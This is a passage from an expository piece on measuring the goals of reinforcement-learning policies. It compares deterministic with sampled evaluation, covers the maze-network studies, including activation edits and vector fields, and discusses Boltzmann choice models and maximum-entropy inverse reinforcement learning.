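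Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, extend the approach to tasks with limits on expected costs, such as driving to a destination without collisions. Under further assumptions, their algorithm converges to the best deterministic policy that respects the limits. A designer can use such a limit to rule out an outcome only after thinking of it, and goal misgeneralisation usually involves an outcome the designer didn't think of.

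### The same reward from a different object

A bound on reward does not limit which object the policy reaches. Suppose both objects in the corridor are worth 1 point and delay doesn't reduce the reward. Every run then earns 1 point, so always taking the most probable action instead of sampling leaves the return unchanged, but the share of runs that end at the near object falls from 59% to 0%.

Giving 1 point for the near object and 0 for the far one usually doesn't fix this. The expected return becomes the probability of reaching the near object, so a bound on the return would be the bound we want, but choices between objects tend to violate the assumption about small changes. Suppose a robot passes a post on the right if its steering angle is positive and on the left if it is negative. Its policy steers at an angle of 0.01 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. Without noise it always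 passes on the right, but with noise it does so only 54% of the time. Dividing both the angle and the standard deviation by ten gives 54% again. However small the noise is, some policy will behave this way, so no finite L works for all of them.

The theorem doesn't apply to maze policies, because they choose among separate moves, and "left" and "up" have no average. A cruder calculation works for them if the maze itself has no randomness. Let P be the product of the probabilities of the actions taken in deterministic evaluation. A sampled rollout follows the same route with probability P, so it reaches the same object with probability at least P.

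If the policy gives its most probable action a probability of 0.99 at each of 20 steps, P is 0.82, and deterministic evaluation is a fair guide to sampled behaviour. In the corridor, P is 0.55 × 0.6⁹, or about 0.6%, which guarantees almost no agreement between the two. This is a worst-case figure, since a policy that strays from the route often returns to it. But deterministic evaluation is only certain to agree with sampled evaluation if the policy is already nearly deterministic.

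### A repeatable map of choices

Deterministic evaluation is useful for studying goals because one run per maze is enough if the maze itself has no randomness. The experimenter can then use every run to test a new maze.

Always taking the most probable action is especially useful in experiments that move only the cheese, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did. If the policy goes somewhere else after the cheese moves by one square, moving the cheese caused the change. The experiments produce a map showing for which cheese positions the policy goes to the cheese and for which it goes to the corner. Anyone with the same network and software should be able to reproduce this map. With sampled actions, each point would need dozens of runs, and the map's borders would still be blurred. Some policies get stuck without random actions, which leaves gaps in the map.

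### Losing the strength of a preference

Deterministic evaluation, which always takes the most probable action, shows which option a policy favors at each point but not by how much. A policy that chooses one arm of a fork with probability 0.51 and a policy that chooses it with probability 0.99 both take it every time under this evaluation. The network's score for that arm exceeds its score for the other by ln(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.04 in the first policy and by ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 in the second.

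Deterministic evaluation, which always takes a policy's most probable action, can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose an indifferent policy chooses a gem over a line with probability 0.51 in every maze, while a decisive policy chooses the gem with probability 0.99 in four-fifths of mazes and 0.01 in the rest. Under deterministic evaluation, the indifferent policy takes the gem 100% of the time and the decisive one 80% of the time, so the indifferent policy appears to prefer gems more strongly. When actions are sampled, the figures are 51% and 79%.

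A tiny change in the network can also reverse the result. If a little more training lowers the indifferent policy's score for the gem by 0.05, the probability of choosing it falls from 0.51 to just under 0.50. The share of runs that end at the gem then drops by about one percentage point when actions are sampled, but from 100% to zero when the policy always takes its most probable action.

Real networks can be very sensitive to small changes. Nagarajan and colleagues tested their network after every 250,000 steps of training and found that its score from any one starting position often changed sharply between tests. They also trained five networks with identical settings and random seeds, so that the only differences came from how graphics processors carry out arithmetic. These differences grew during training until the final scores had a standard deviation of 12% of their average. Both results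 concern game scores in Breakout, not choices between objects, but a choice that depends on a 0.04 difference in scores is unlikely to be more stable.

Testing in many mazes reduces the problem if the strength of the preference varies from maze to maze, because a small change in the network then reverses the choice only in the mazes where the preference was already weak. Testing in many mazes doesn't help if the preference is very weak in all of them.

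The most probable action can even lead away from the object that the agent heads for most often. Suppose a square has three exits. One leads to the line and has probability 0.4, and the other two lead to the gem and have probability 0.3 each. Under deterministic evaluation, the agent always takes the exit to the line, although it heads for the gem 60% of the time when its actions are sampled.

The same reversal can happen over several steps. Suppose the policy turns left at a first junction with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. The right-hand path leads to the line. The left-hand path leads to a second junction, where the policy chooses the gem with probability 0.55 and the line with probability 0.45. Deterministic evaluation always ends at the gem, but sampled runs end there only 0.6 × 0.55 = 33% of the time. Unlike the corridor policy, this one never steps backwards, so the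 reversal doesn't depend on backtracking.

### Memorised routes

When both the policy and the environment are deterministic, a run may also fail to show whether the policy is responding to what it observes. In the original Atari test suite, each game started in the same state and the same moves always led to the same result, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of moves.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute, which stores the sequences it has tried and their results, follows the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move to find a better one. They compared it with agents that respond to the screen, including DQN, the standard deep Q-learning agent. They also cite an earlier comparison, under different rules, in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

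Their remedy is "sticky actions". At every step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. The table shows average scores after training with and without this change.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
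| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

On Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in the deterministic versions and far less in the versions with sticky actions, while DQN's scores hardly changed. Machado and colleagues argue that random starting positions would not have been enough, because everything after the start is still predictable and methods like the Brute still do well. They also decided against replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, since in some games a single wrong move is fatal.

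Sticky actions add randomness to the environment, so using them is not a reason to sample the policy's actions. The policy can still take its most probable action every time. Nagarajan and colleagues did this when they tested one of their groups of networks without exploration in a sticky version of Breakout, using the same 100 random seeds for every network.

In a maze, sticky actions would sometimes carry a policy past the square where it meant to turn. A policy that had memorised "six steps right, then up" would then run into a wall, while one that was heading for the cheese would correct its course. Unfamiliar mazes largely serve the same purpose, because a route memorised in one maze rarely leads to the cheese in another. But when a policy is tested in the mazes it trained on, reaching the cheese by its most probable actions is weak evidence that it is seeking cheese. Adding sticky actions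 strengthens the evidence but makes the outcome of a run random again, so the experimenter has to return to averaging over many runs.

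## Reading the action probabilities instead of watching runs

Averaging takes many runs, and always taking the most probable action hides how much more probable it is than the others. Anyone who has the network can avoid both problems by printing the probability it computes for each action at every step.

Mini and colleagues used this method in 2023 to study a maze network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. They wrote that sampling rollouts "adds a lot of noise", and it's hard to remember afterwards what the policy did in which part of a maze. The network has 3.5 million parameters and receives a small picture of the whole maze at each step. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right, and in some new mazes the policy still heads for that corner instead of the cheese.

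### One run in each of 5,239 mazes

The study's statistics began with ordinary rollouts. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest route between any two squares. The routes from the start to the cheese and to the corner begin together and usually split at a square that Mini and colleagues call the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and a run gives no evidence about which of the two the policy is aiming at.

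Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 mazes at random and ran the policy once in each. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the top-right block. That left 5,239 runs, of which 71.4% reached the cheese.

They then tried to predict the outcome from the layout with logistic regression, which fits a formula that turns features of a maze into a probability. They fitted it to 80% of the mazes, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this with ten random splits. Three distances were enough to predict 82.4% of outcomes correctly:

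- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

Policies reached the cheese less often when any of these was larger. Always guessing "reaches the cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. (The project's first post reports 83.3% against a baseline of 69.1%. Those figures come from an earlier analysis with four distances, one of which the researchers later judged a statistical artefact.)

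The paper concludes that the policy's goal depends on the context and is not chosen at random. The regression supports this even though each maze had only one run. If the policy had the same chance of reaching the cheese in every maze, no feature could have raised the regression's accuracy above 71.4%.

### How accurate a prediction can be

Some or all of the remaining 17.6% of outcomes may be sampling noise rather than a part of the policy's goal that nobody has understood yet. If the policy reaches the cheese in a particular maze with probability q, the best prediction is the more likely outcome, which is right with probability max(q, 1 − q). The average of this probability over all mazes is the highest expected accuracy for any method of predicting single runs, even one based on complete knowledge of the network.

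The three policies in the earlier table all reach the cheese in 70% of runs. The ceiling is 70% for the policy with the same chance in every maze, 90% for the mixed policy, and 100% for the policy that either always or never reaches the cheese in a given maze.

For the maze network, the ceiling on prediction accuracy is probably at least 84%, because a regression on six distances reached 84.1%. The single runs don't show whether it is higher. If it is about 84%, the six distances already capture everything predictable about the outcome. If it is close to 100%, the policy is nearly deterministic, and about 16% of outcomes depend on something the distances miss.

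The data do limit the noise, though. If m is the smaller of q and 1 − q, a ceiling of at least 84.1% means that m averages at most 0.159. The sampling variance within a maze is q(1 − q) = m(1 − m), and because this curve bends downwards, its average can't exceed 0.159 × 0.841 = 0.134. The total variance is 0.714 × 0.286 = 0.204, so at least a third of it comes from differences between mazes. Two runs in the same maze would disagree at most 27% of the time on average, compared with 41% if all mazes were alike. The paper is right that context matters, but these data don't show how much of the remaining variance is chance.

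### Which distances matter

Sampling noise can also create a false effect of distance. In a follow-up on the statistics, two of the researchers pointed out that cheese fewer steps away needs a shorter chain of correct random moves, so the policy could reach it more often without preferring it. The same effect favoured the near object in the corridor despite an even split at the fork, and a regression on those outcomes would show an effect of closeness.

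To get around this, they edited mazes by hand, lengthening the route to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. They then read the probability of the first move towards the cheese at the decision square. This probability reliably fell, although no extra random moves were involved. Step distance therefore has a real effect, though the regression may misstate its size.

The evidence on straight-line distance from the decision square is weaker. Dropping it from the regression lowers accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, Mini and colleagues found that including this distance didn't help in some regressions, and they didn't know why.

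The paper also reports regressions for 13 networks, including the main one, trained with cheese regions of different sizes. In all 13, the policy reached the cheese less often when the cheese was more steps from the decision square or further from the corner. A greater straight-line distance from the decision square had the same effect in nine networks, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. Each regression used only about 550 mazes, so some of this variation is probably noise. Still, the paper's claim that nearby cheese "perceptually activated" the pursuit of cheese relies on straight-line distance, which had the least consistent effect of the three.

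Noise could also explain why the distance from the cheese to the corner was the strongest predictor. An episode continues after the mouse reaches the corner, so the mouse keeps moving and might stumble on nearby cheese, which ends the episode. But a wandering mouse has to walk around walls, so if stumbling were the main reason, the number of steps between cheese and corner should predict the outcome better than the straight-line distance. It probably isn't the main reason, because the steps alone predict 73.2% of outcomes, while the straight-line distance alone predicts 77.3%.

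### An arrow in every square

Mini and colleagues' main tool for reading the probabilities was a picture called a vector field. The software puts the mouse on each open square in turn, runs the network once (a "forward pass") and draws an arrow with the components

x = P(right) − P(left), y = P(up) − P(down).

The picture covers the whole maze and comes out the same every time. *[ASoT] Policy Trajectory Visualization*, a short note from the same project, plots these arrows at successive stages of training and finds that the network learned to avoid different walls at different times.

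Anyone who repeats this has to add up the probabilities of outputs that mean the same action, because the network has 15 outputs for only five actions. Langosco and colleagues used the same design for several games. Three outputs mean "left", three mean "right", one each means "up" and "down", and seven mean "do nothing". If "up" has probability 0.30 and the three outputs for "right" have 0.15 each, "right" is the most probable action, with a total of 0.45, even though "up" is the most probable single output.

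An arrow also leaves out two numbers, the sums P(right) + P(left) and P(up) + P(down). The five probabilities add up to 1, so four of them can vary freely, and the arrow keeps only two numbers. A square without an arrow may be one where the policy always stands still, or one where it goes left half the time and right half the time. This matters for a study of goals because the second case could be a decision square with an equally attractive object on each side.

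The length of an arrow also depends on the layout. If the policy goes left with probability 0.45 and right with probability 0.55, the arrow has a length of 0.10. If the same two paths lead up and right, the length is 0.71. A short arrow therefore does not by itself indicate a weak preference. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows lose information, but say they work well enough for judging behaviour by eye. That seems fair as long as nobody uses them to measure preferences.

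The researchers report that vector fields quickly dispelled mistaken ideas about the policy. The clearest correction concerned its goals. They had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and had treated mazes that fitted neither as exceptions. In one of these mazes, the policy settles well below the top-right block. They found similar behavior in several others and concluded that the policy's goals are richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the corner". A mouse that stops in an odd place during a single rollout looks lost, but an unlucky run can't explain the stop if the arrows from much of the maze lead there.

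The published pictures don't show how common any behaviour is, because Mini and colleagues chose mazes that were interesting and easy to read. They warn that this selection gives a biased view of the network.

### Probabilities at the decision square

For comparisons across many mazes, one number per maze is more useful than a picture. Mini and colleagues used the probability of the first step towards the cheese at the decision square. This probability has no sampling error, and reading it takes one forward pass. An experimenter watching sampled choices would need about 1,560 choices before a change and as many after it to detect a fall from 0.50 to 0.45, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power.

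This precision made it practical to alter the network and look for the effect. The researchers recorded the network's activations at a layer about halfway through. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from the picture to the action scores. The researchers recorded them with the mouse at the start, once with the cheese in the picture and once without, and called the difference the "cheese vector", which has 32,768 entries. They then subtracted this vector from the activations, whatever the mouse's position. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

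Adding the vector instead of subtracting it had almost no effect, which would be odd if the vector represented a desire for cheese. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that subtracting it hides the cheese from the network. If the network already detects the cheese, a stronger signal would then make no difference. Other results fit this idea. In many mazes, subtracting the vector produces the same arrows as removing the cheese, though in some the arrows differ. A vector from one maze also works in another if the cheese is within about two squares of the same position.

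Mini and colleagues also made a vector for the direction of the corner by comparing a maze with a copy in which an open path reaches further into the top right. Adding this vector raised the probability of heading for the corner, but subtracting it did not lower that probability.

They also tested individual parts of the layer. Its activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, and in eleven of them the high values follow the cheese around the maze. The researchers replaced the activations in these eleven channels with those from another maze and checked whether the most probable action at the decision square changed. Over 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the cheese's position, the second figure would be close to zero, so the researchers concede that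 the channels also weakly affect the action in some other way.

Looking only at the most probable action is crude here too, because it misses a fall in that action's probability from 0.95 to 0.55. The paper also gives the average change in the action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. Replacing the eleven channels changed the probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese positions matched and by 1.26% when the positions were random. For eleven channels picked at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. The contrast is in the right direction but much smaller.

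This may be partly because the average gives a dead-end square as much weight as the decision square. A commenter on Mini and colleagues' post made the related criticism that many small changes in unimportant squares can obscure an important one. He suggested looking at the stationary distribution, the share of time the policy spends on each square in the long run.

### Scoring a whole route

A probability at one square describes one step. To score a whole route, Mini and colleagues take the shortest path from the start to a target square, multiply the probabilities of the t actions along it, and take the t-th root:

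score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t).

This "normalised path probability" is the geometric mean of the step probabilities, so if every step has probability 0.9, the score is 0.9 for a route of any length. Taking the root keeps squares from scoring badly just because they are distant, but the resulting score doesn't measure how often the policy arrives. If each of 20 steps has probability 0.9, the mouse completes the route without a wrong move only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). But if the other 10% of moves are single steps back along a corridor without branches, the mouse always arrives eventually, after about 25 steps on average.

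The score can also hide a low probability at the one step that matters. Suppose the policy follows a 20-step route with probability 0.99 at every step except the decision square, where it turns towards the target only 5% of the time. Its score is still 0.85, close to the 0.9 of a policy that takes every step with probability 0.9.

The paper uses this score to measure how well an edit can redirect the policy. The researchers set a single activation in channel 55, one of the eleven channels, to +5.5 at the position corresponding to the target square, and the mouse often went to that square. In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average score over all target squares was 0.647. Smaller edits to all eleven channels at once raised the average to 0.695.

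These scores are per-step probabilities, not arrival rates. If every step on a 20-step route had these probabilities, the mouse would complete the route without a wrong move in 0.02% and 0.07% of runs, respectively. Real step probabilities vary along a route and mice recover from wrong moves, so the true arrival rates may be far higher. The scores are more useful for comparing edits. Putting real cheese on the target square gave higher scores than either edit, so Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they hadn't found.

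It is unclear how natural these edits are. Channel 55 is normally around 0.6 where the cheese is, so +5.5 is about nine times the usual signal. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, an account of a later master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a similar experiment with Heist, a maze game with three keys and a gem. When no locks blocked the way, the policy took the blue key first about 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time. The account cautions that such an edit may work through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. By that standard, the channel replacements are better evidence about the maze network than the +5.5 edit, because they use only activations the network produces in real mazes.

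It is also unclear what channel 55 represents. A commenter on Mini and colleagues' post asked why they called it part of the policy's motivation when it might just record where the cheese is. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, replied that by "motivation" he meant whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a target, including the record of the target's position. On that definition the channel counts as part of the motivation, but the edit then shows that the experimenters can move the target, not that they can change how much the policy favours it.

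### Computing arrival probabilities exactly

In a small maze, an experimenter can calculate arrival probabilities from step probabilities without sampling. The policy has no memory and moves in the maze have no added randomness, so the chance of each next square depends only on the current square. This makes the process a Markov chain, which is "absorbing" if some squares end the run and the policy is certain to reach one of them eventually.

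Let Q be the table of probabilities of moving from each ordinary square to each other ordinary square, and R the table of probabilities of moving from each ordinary square to each ending. The chance of reaching a given ending at exactly step k + 1 is an entry of QᵏR, because the policy makes k moves among ordinary squares and then one to the ending. Adding this up over all k gives the arrival probabilities

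B = (I + Q + Q² + …)R = (I − Q)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The sum works out for the same reason that 1 + x + x² + … equals 1/(1 − x) when x is between 0 and 1.

The corridor is a good check. Its far arm has nine squares between the fork and the object, but one row can represent the whole arm because the gambler's ruin formula already gave the chance of crossing those squares without returning to the fork, 0.339. In the table below, the first three columns of numbers are Q and the last two are R.

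| From | To fork | To near arm | To far arm | To near object | To far object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fork | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Near arm | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Far arm | 0.661 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.339 |

For a run that starts at the fork, the first row of (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the average number of visits to the fork (2.190), the near arm (0.986) and the far arm (1.205). Multiplying by R gives 0.986 × 0.60 = 0.59 for the near object and 1.205 × 0.339 = 0.41 for the far one. The 59% for the near object is the same as before, with no margin of error.

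The other rows of B give the chances from other squares. The policy ends at the near object 84% of the time once it has entered the near arm, and 39% of the time when it has just entered the far arm. The 0.45 and 0.55 at the fork are exact, but this policy is so noisy that the arm it enters doesn't reliably predict which object it reaches.

The calculation takes little computation for mazes of this kind because the game's grid is only 25 by 25. It requires at most 625 forward passes and at most 625 linear equations, which an ordinary computer can solve in well under a second. The same number of forward passes would produce only about 20 rollouts of 30 steps, with a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. Computing q for each of the 5,239 mazes would also give the accuracy ceiling directly, and a regression could then predict q instead of the result of a single draw.

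The experimenter has to choose the endings with care. The network gives every action at least a tiny probability, and in this game only the cheese ends an episode. A policy that could run forever would therefore reach the cheese with probability 1 in every maze, however strongly it favoured the corner. Whether a real run reaches the cheese depends partly on its time limit.

One solution is to treat the corner as an ending too, so that q becomes the chance of reaching the cheese before the corner. This works badly in mazes where the policy settles somewhere short of the corner, because whichever ending it eventually drifts to is counted as its choice, however long that takes. The alternative is to set a limit of K steps and add up only the first K terms, (I + Q + … + Qᴷ⁻¹)R. The sum in brackets gives the average number of visits to each square within the limit, much like the commenter's stationary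 distribution. It can reveal a place where the policy spends much of its time but that nobody had listed as a candidate goal.

### Where the method runs out

The exact calculation needs a complete list of situations, and each entry has to include everything that affects the next action. In a Heist level with three keys and no locks, the policy's next move may depend on which keys it has already collected. There are eight possible combinations of keys, so the list needs eight entries for each square, which is still manageable. For a language model, the situation is the whole text so far. If the model chooses among 50,000 word fragments at each step, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible continuations of ten fragments. An experimenter can still read the probabilities for the next fragment, but has to sample to find out how the text is likely to end.

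Memory causes a similar problem, because a network with memory may act differently on the same square depending on how it got there. One arrow per square then no longer describes its behavior. The list would have to include every possible state of the memory, and there are usually too many to enumerate.

A vector field also gives squares the policy never visits the same prominence as the rest. The mouse always starts in the bottom left, and a well-trained policy may hardly ever enter some dead ends. Arrows there show what the policy would do if someone placed the mouse there. This can be useful for studying the policy's goals, but training may have done little to shape those outputs, and they have little effect on real runs. Weighting each square by its average number of visits distinguishes what the policy does in real runs from what it would do if the mouse were placed elsewhere.

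### Several goals or one

People can know the exact action probabilities and still disagree about how to describe the goal. Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing several goals, which are active in different contexts. Their project grew out of shard theory, which *Exploring shard-like behavior* summarises as the view that reinforcement-learning agents consist of "contextually activated decision influences". The rival view is that a single utility function, which gives every outcome a fixed value, would describe the behaviour just as well.

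The simplest such function gives the cheese a value C and the corner a value K, and multiplies each by a discount factor γ for every step it takes to get there. At the decision square, the policy should favour the cheese if

C·γᶜ > K·γᵏ,

where c and k are the numbers of steps to the cheese and to the corner. Only steps count in this formula. If straight-line distance has an influence of its own, the formula is wrong, but the evidence for that influence is shaky.

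The effect of the cheese's distance from the corner is a better argument against discounting as the explanation. In one maze described by Mini and colleagues, the policy makes a detour of four squares to get the cheese. In another, where the cheese is much further from the corner, it doesn't make a detour of two. Discounting could explain this only if the corner were far fewer steps away in the second maze, which is unlikely because a decision square two steps from the cheese is also far from the corner.

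Defenders of a single utility function can propose a more complex one, and the researchers sketched a candidate. In it, the agent gets more utility on each turn the closer it is to the top right, the cheese adds a fixed bonus, and the agent doesn't know that the cheese ends the game. Such an agent would pick up cheese near the corner but be reluctant to stay behind for cheese far from it. The researchers doubted that this model would fit the numbers but thought it deserved a fair test. The regression can't show whether the agent has a single utility function, because one that includes the same three distances could predict the same 82.4% of outcomes.

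Action probabilities from the whole maze could help show whether the policy has a single utility function. An agent with one fixed utility function and a constant discount factor sticks to its plans, so if fetching the cheese is the best plan on one square, it is still the best plan one step closer. Statistics from the decision square alone can't test this. If the probabilities in many mazes favour moving towards the cheese on one square and away from it on the next, it is hard to argue that the policy has a single utility function. The researchers weakly suspected that the policy is inconsistent in this way.

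Later work on the same network looked at how it combines the competing influences. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer push the mouse up, right, down or left. These pushes lead to the cheese when it is in the top-right block, but often lead to the top right even when the cheese is elsewhere. The mouse moves in the direction with the larger total push, and a commenter and the post's author agreed that this fits shard theory. But it is weak evidence against the rival view, because any network that adds up scores for each action behaves this way, including one whose scores come from a single utility function.

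Another commenter objected that the network was too weak to support general conclusions. He predicted that an agent trained with a more capable algorithm would reach the cheese in over 90% of the test mazes, and that a single objective would describe such an agent better. Turner replied that the network was good at its task, since it got the cheese in nearly every training episode, as did a version with a quarter as many channels per layer. Both could be right, because a network can master its training mazes and still learn a looser set of tendencies than a stronger agent would.

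## Treating noisy choices as evidence of preference

Even if the network gives an 81% probability of turning towards the cheese, that number doesn't show how much more the policy values the cheese than the corner. People who model the noise assume that the more a policy values an option, the more often it picks that option. On this view, the randomness is useful, because a policy that always made the same choice would reveal the order of its preferences but not their strength.

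A policy's mistakes can also reveal preferences that its usual moves don't show. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, walk through small grids to a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door for it to open. In these, the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17%. In grids with two equally short routes and a key on one of them, it collected the key 67.3% of the time, while an agent with no interest in keys would do so about half the time. Someone who looked only at the most common moves in the grids without a door would see the model walk competently to the goal and miss its attraction to the key.

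### The Boltzmann choice rule

For a choice between A and B, the Boltzmann-rational rule is

P(A) = exp(V(A)/T) / [exp(V(A)/T) + exp(V(B)/T)],

where V is the value of an option and T is the temperature. Dividing P(A) by P(B) and taking logarithms gives

V(A) − V(B) = T·ln[P(A)/P(B)].

If a policy picks A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, then at temperature 1 the value of A exceeds that of B by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. An even split gives a difference of zero, and a 99-to-1 split gives about 4.6. Going from 80% to 99% therefore takes a larger increase in the difference than going from 50% to 80%. Temperature 1 is only a convention, since doubling all the values and the temperature leaves the choice probabilities the same.

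The rule has the same form as the formula that turns a network's scores into action probabilities. Any set of non-zero action probabilities fits that formula for some scores. The rule is more restrictive because it gives each outcome, such as reaching a gem, a fixed V that must predict choices in many situations.

The claim that the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in value between the two options can be tested. Suppose a policy picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. A must then be worth ln 4 + ln 4 = ln 16 more than C, so the policy should pick A over C 16 times out of 17, or about 94% of the time. If it does so only 70% of the time, no set of values fits all three rates.

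Statisticians and psychologists used such rules long before machine-learning researchers did. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and the researchers used one such rule to turn those choices into a reward function. They trace the rule to the Bradley-Terry model of 1952 and the Luce-Shepard choice rule, and compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

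### Inferring rewards from whole routes

A run through a maze involves many choices, and the observer may not know which features of the outcome matter to the policy. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed a way to do this for noisy behaviour so that they could predict taxi drivers' routes.

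Ziebart and colleagues describe each path a driver could take by a list of feature counts f, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assume that the path's reward is a weighted sum θ·f. The task is to find the weights θ. Requiring the observed paths to be optimal doesn't determine the weights, because every path is optimal when all the weights are zero. Ziebart and colleagues instead look for a probability distribution over paths whose average feature counts match the observed averages, f̃. Any such distribution has the same average reward as the driver's paths, whatever the true weights are.

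Many distributions satisfy this condition, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, which favours no path more than the matching requires. To find it, maximise −Σ P ln P subject to Σ P·f = f̃ and Σ P = 1. With multipliers θ and λ for the two constraints, setting the derivative for each path to zero gives

−ln P − 1 + θ·f + λ = 0, so P(path) = exp(θ·f)/Z(θ),

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann rule with whole paths as the options and a temperature of 1.

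The weights come from repeated small corrections. The logarithm of the probability that the model gives the observed paths has the gradient

f̃ − (the model's average feature counts),

so the algorithm raises the weight of any feature that the model produces too rarely. Take two paths, one to A and one to B, with a single feature that counts arrivals at A. If 80% of the observed runs reach A, f̃ is 0.8. With θ = 0 the model predicts 50%, so the gradient is 0.3 and θ rises. It stops rising when exp(θ)/(exp(θ) + 1) = 0.8, which is at θ = ln 4 again.

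Real road networks contain too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, adding up exp(reward) over all the ways of continuing from each junction. The ratios of these sums give the probability of each turn, and a forward pass gives the expected number of visits to each road.

The values inferred from a policy's choices can depend on whether the options are taken to be whole paths or single actions. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. Their path model gives each route a probability of one third. A rule that compares only the best outcome after each action gives the separate route a probability of one half and each of the others one quarter. Suppose the shared road leads to a gem by two routes, the other road leads to a line, and a policy goes to the gem two-thirds of the time. Under the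 path model, the inferred values of the gem and the line are equal. Under the action rule, the inferred value of the gem is higher by ln 2, or 0.69.

In the corridor, the near object comes out worth 0.37 more than the far one if the options are the two endings, but the far object comes out worth 0.20 more if the options are the two arms at the fork. The path model can also include the number of steps as a feature. The corridor policy takes 17.6 steps on average and ends at the near object in 59% of runs. The weights that reproduce both figures make the far object worth 2.1 more than the near one, with a penalty of 0.72 per step. The fitted model enters the near arm on 46% of its visits to the fork, close to the policy's 45%, although it wasn't fitted to that figure. It is less accurate inside the near arm, where it steps outward 49% of the time, compared with 60% for the policy.

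The path model has an advantage here because it can separate a preference for the near object from the ease of reaching it, but only if the observer includes distance as a feature.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted their path model to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh and tested it on 7,403 trips. Given the start and destination, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for the action rule and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The path model also gave a typical trip about 2.9 times the probability that the action rule did. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the model's restrictive form of reward, a weighted sum of hand-picked features, with a neural network.

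### One score for each object

Brown and Young tested the Boltzmann rule on 108 maze agents. They first trained 12 agents, each to reach one kind of object: a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different red or black object, which gave 96 more. They left out blue at this stage because blue and red each occupy one colour channel, so the results would mirror each other. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps per agent, in random 8-by-8 mazes. Agents earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step.

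For testing, Brown and Young added the colour green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. They ran every agent 100 times with each pair and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

They then fitted one score per object by the Elo method, in which

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400)).

This is the Boltzmann rule in different units, and an 80/20 split corresponds to about 241 points. The method treats "neither" as a 25th competitor. If an agent reaches A in 50% of runs, B in 20% and neither in 30%, the method counts this as three contests. A beats B 71 to 29, A beats "neither" 62.5 to 37.5, and "neither" beats B 60 to 40. Brown and Young set the score of "neither" to zero, so a negative score means an agent is more likely to run out of time than to go to that object.

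The researchers tested the scores by fitting them to three-quarters of the pairs and predicting the rest, rotating so that every pair was held out. For 89.73% of held-out pairs, with a standard error of 0.18 percentage points, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often. The researchers quote this figure when discussing the 108 agents, but it is an average over nearly 300, including agents trained with distracting objects in the maze.

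This is good evidence that the agents rank objects consistently, which nothing in their training required. It is weaker evidence for the Boltzmann rule, because any consistent ranking predicts directions well even if the rates don't follow the formula.

Brown and Young leave out pairs where the two rates differ by less than 10 percentage points, which makes the test easier. But some near-ties stay in the test. If an agent is indifferent between two objects and reaches one or the other in every run, 100 runs will still show a gap of 10 points or more 37% of the time. No method can predict the direction of these gaps better than chance, so the highest possible accuracy is below 100%, by an amount that depends on how many pairs are close.

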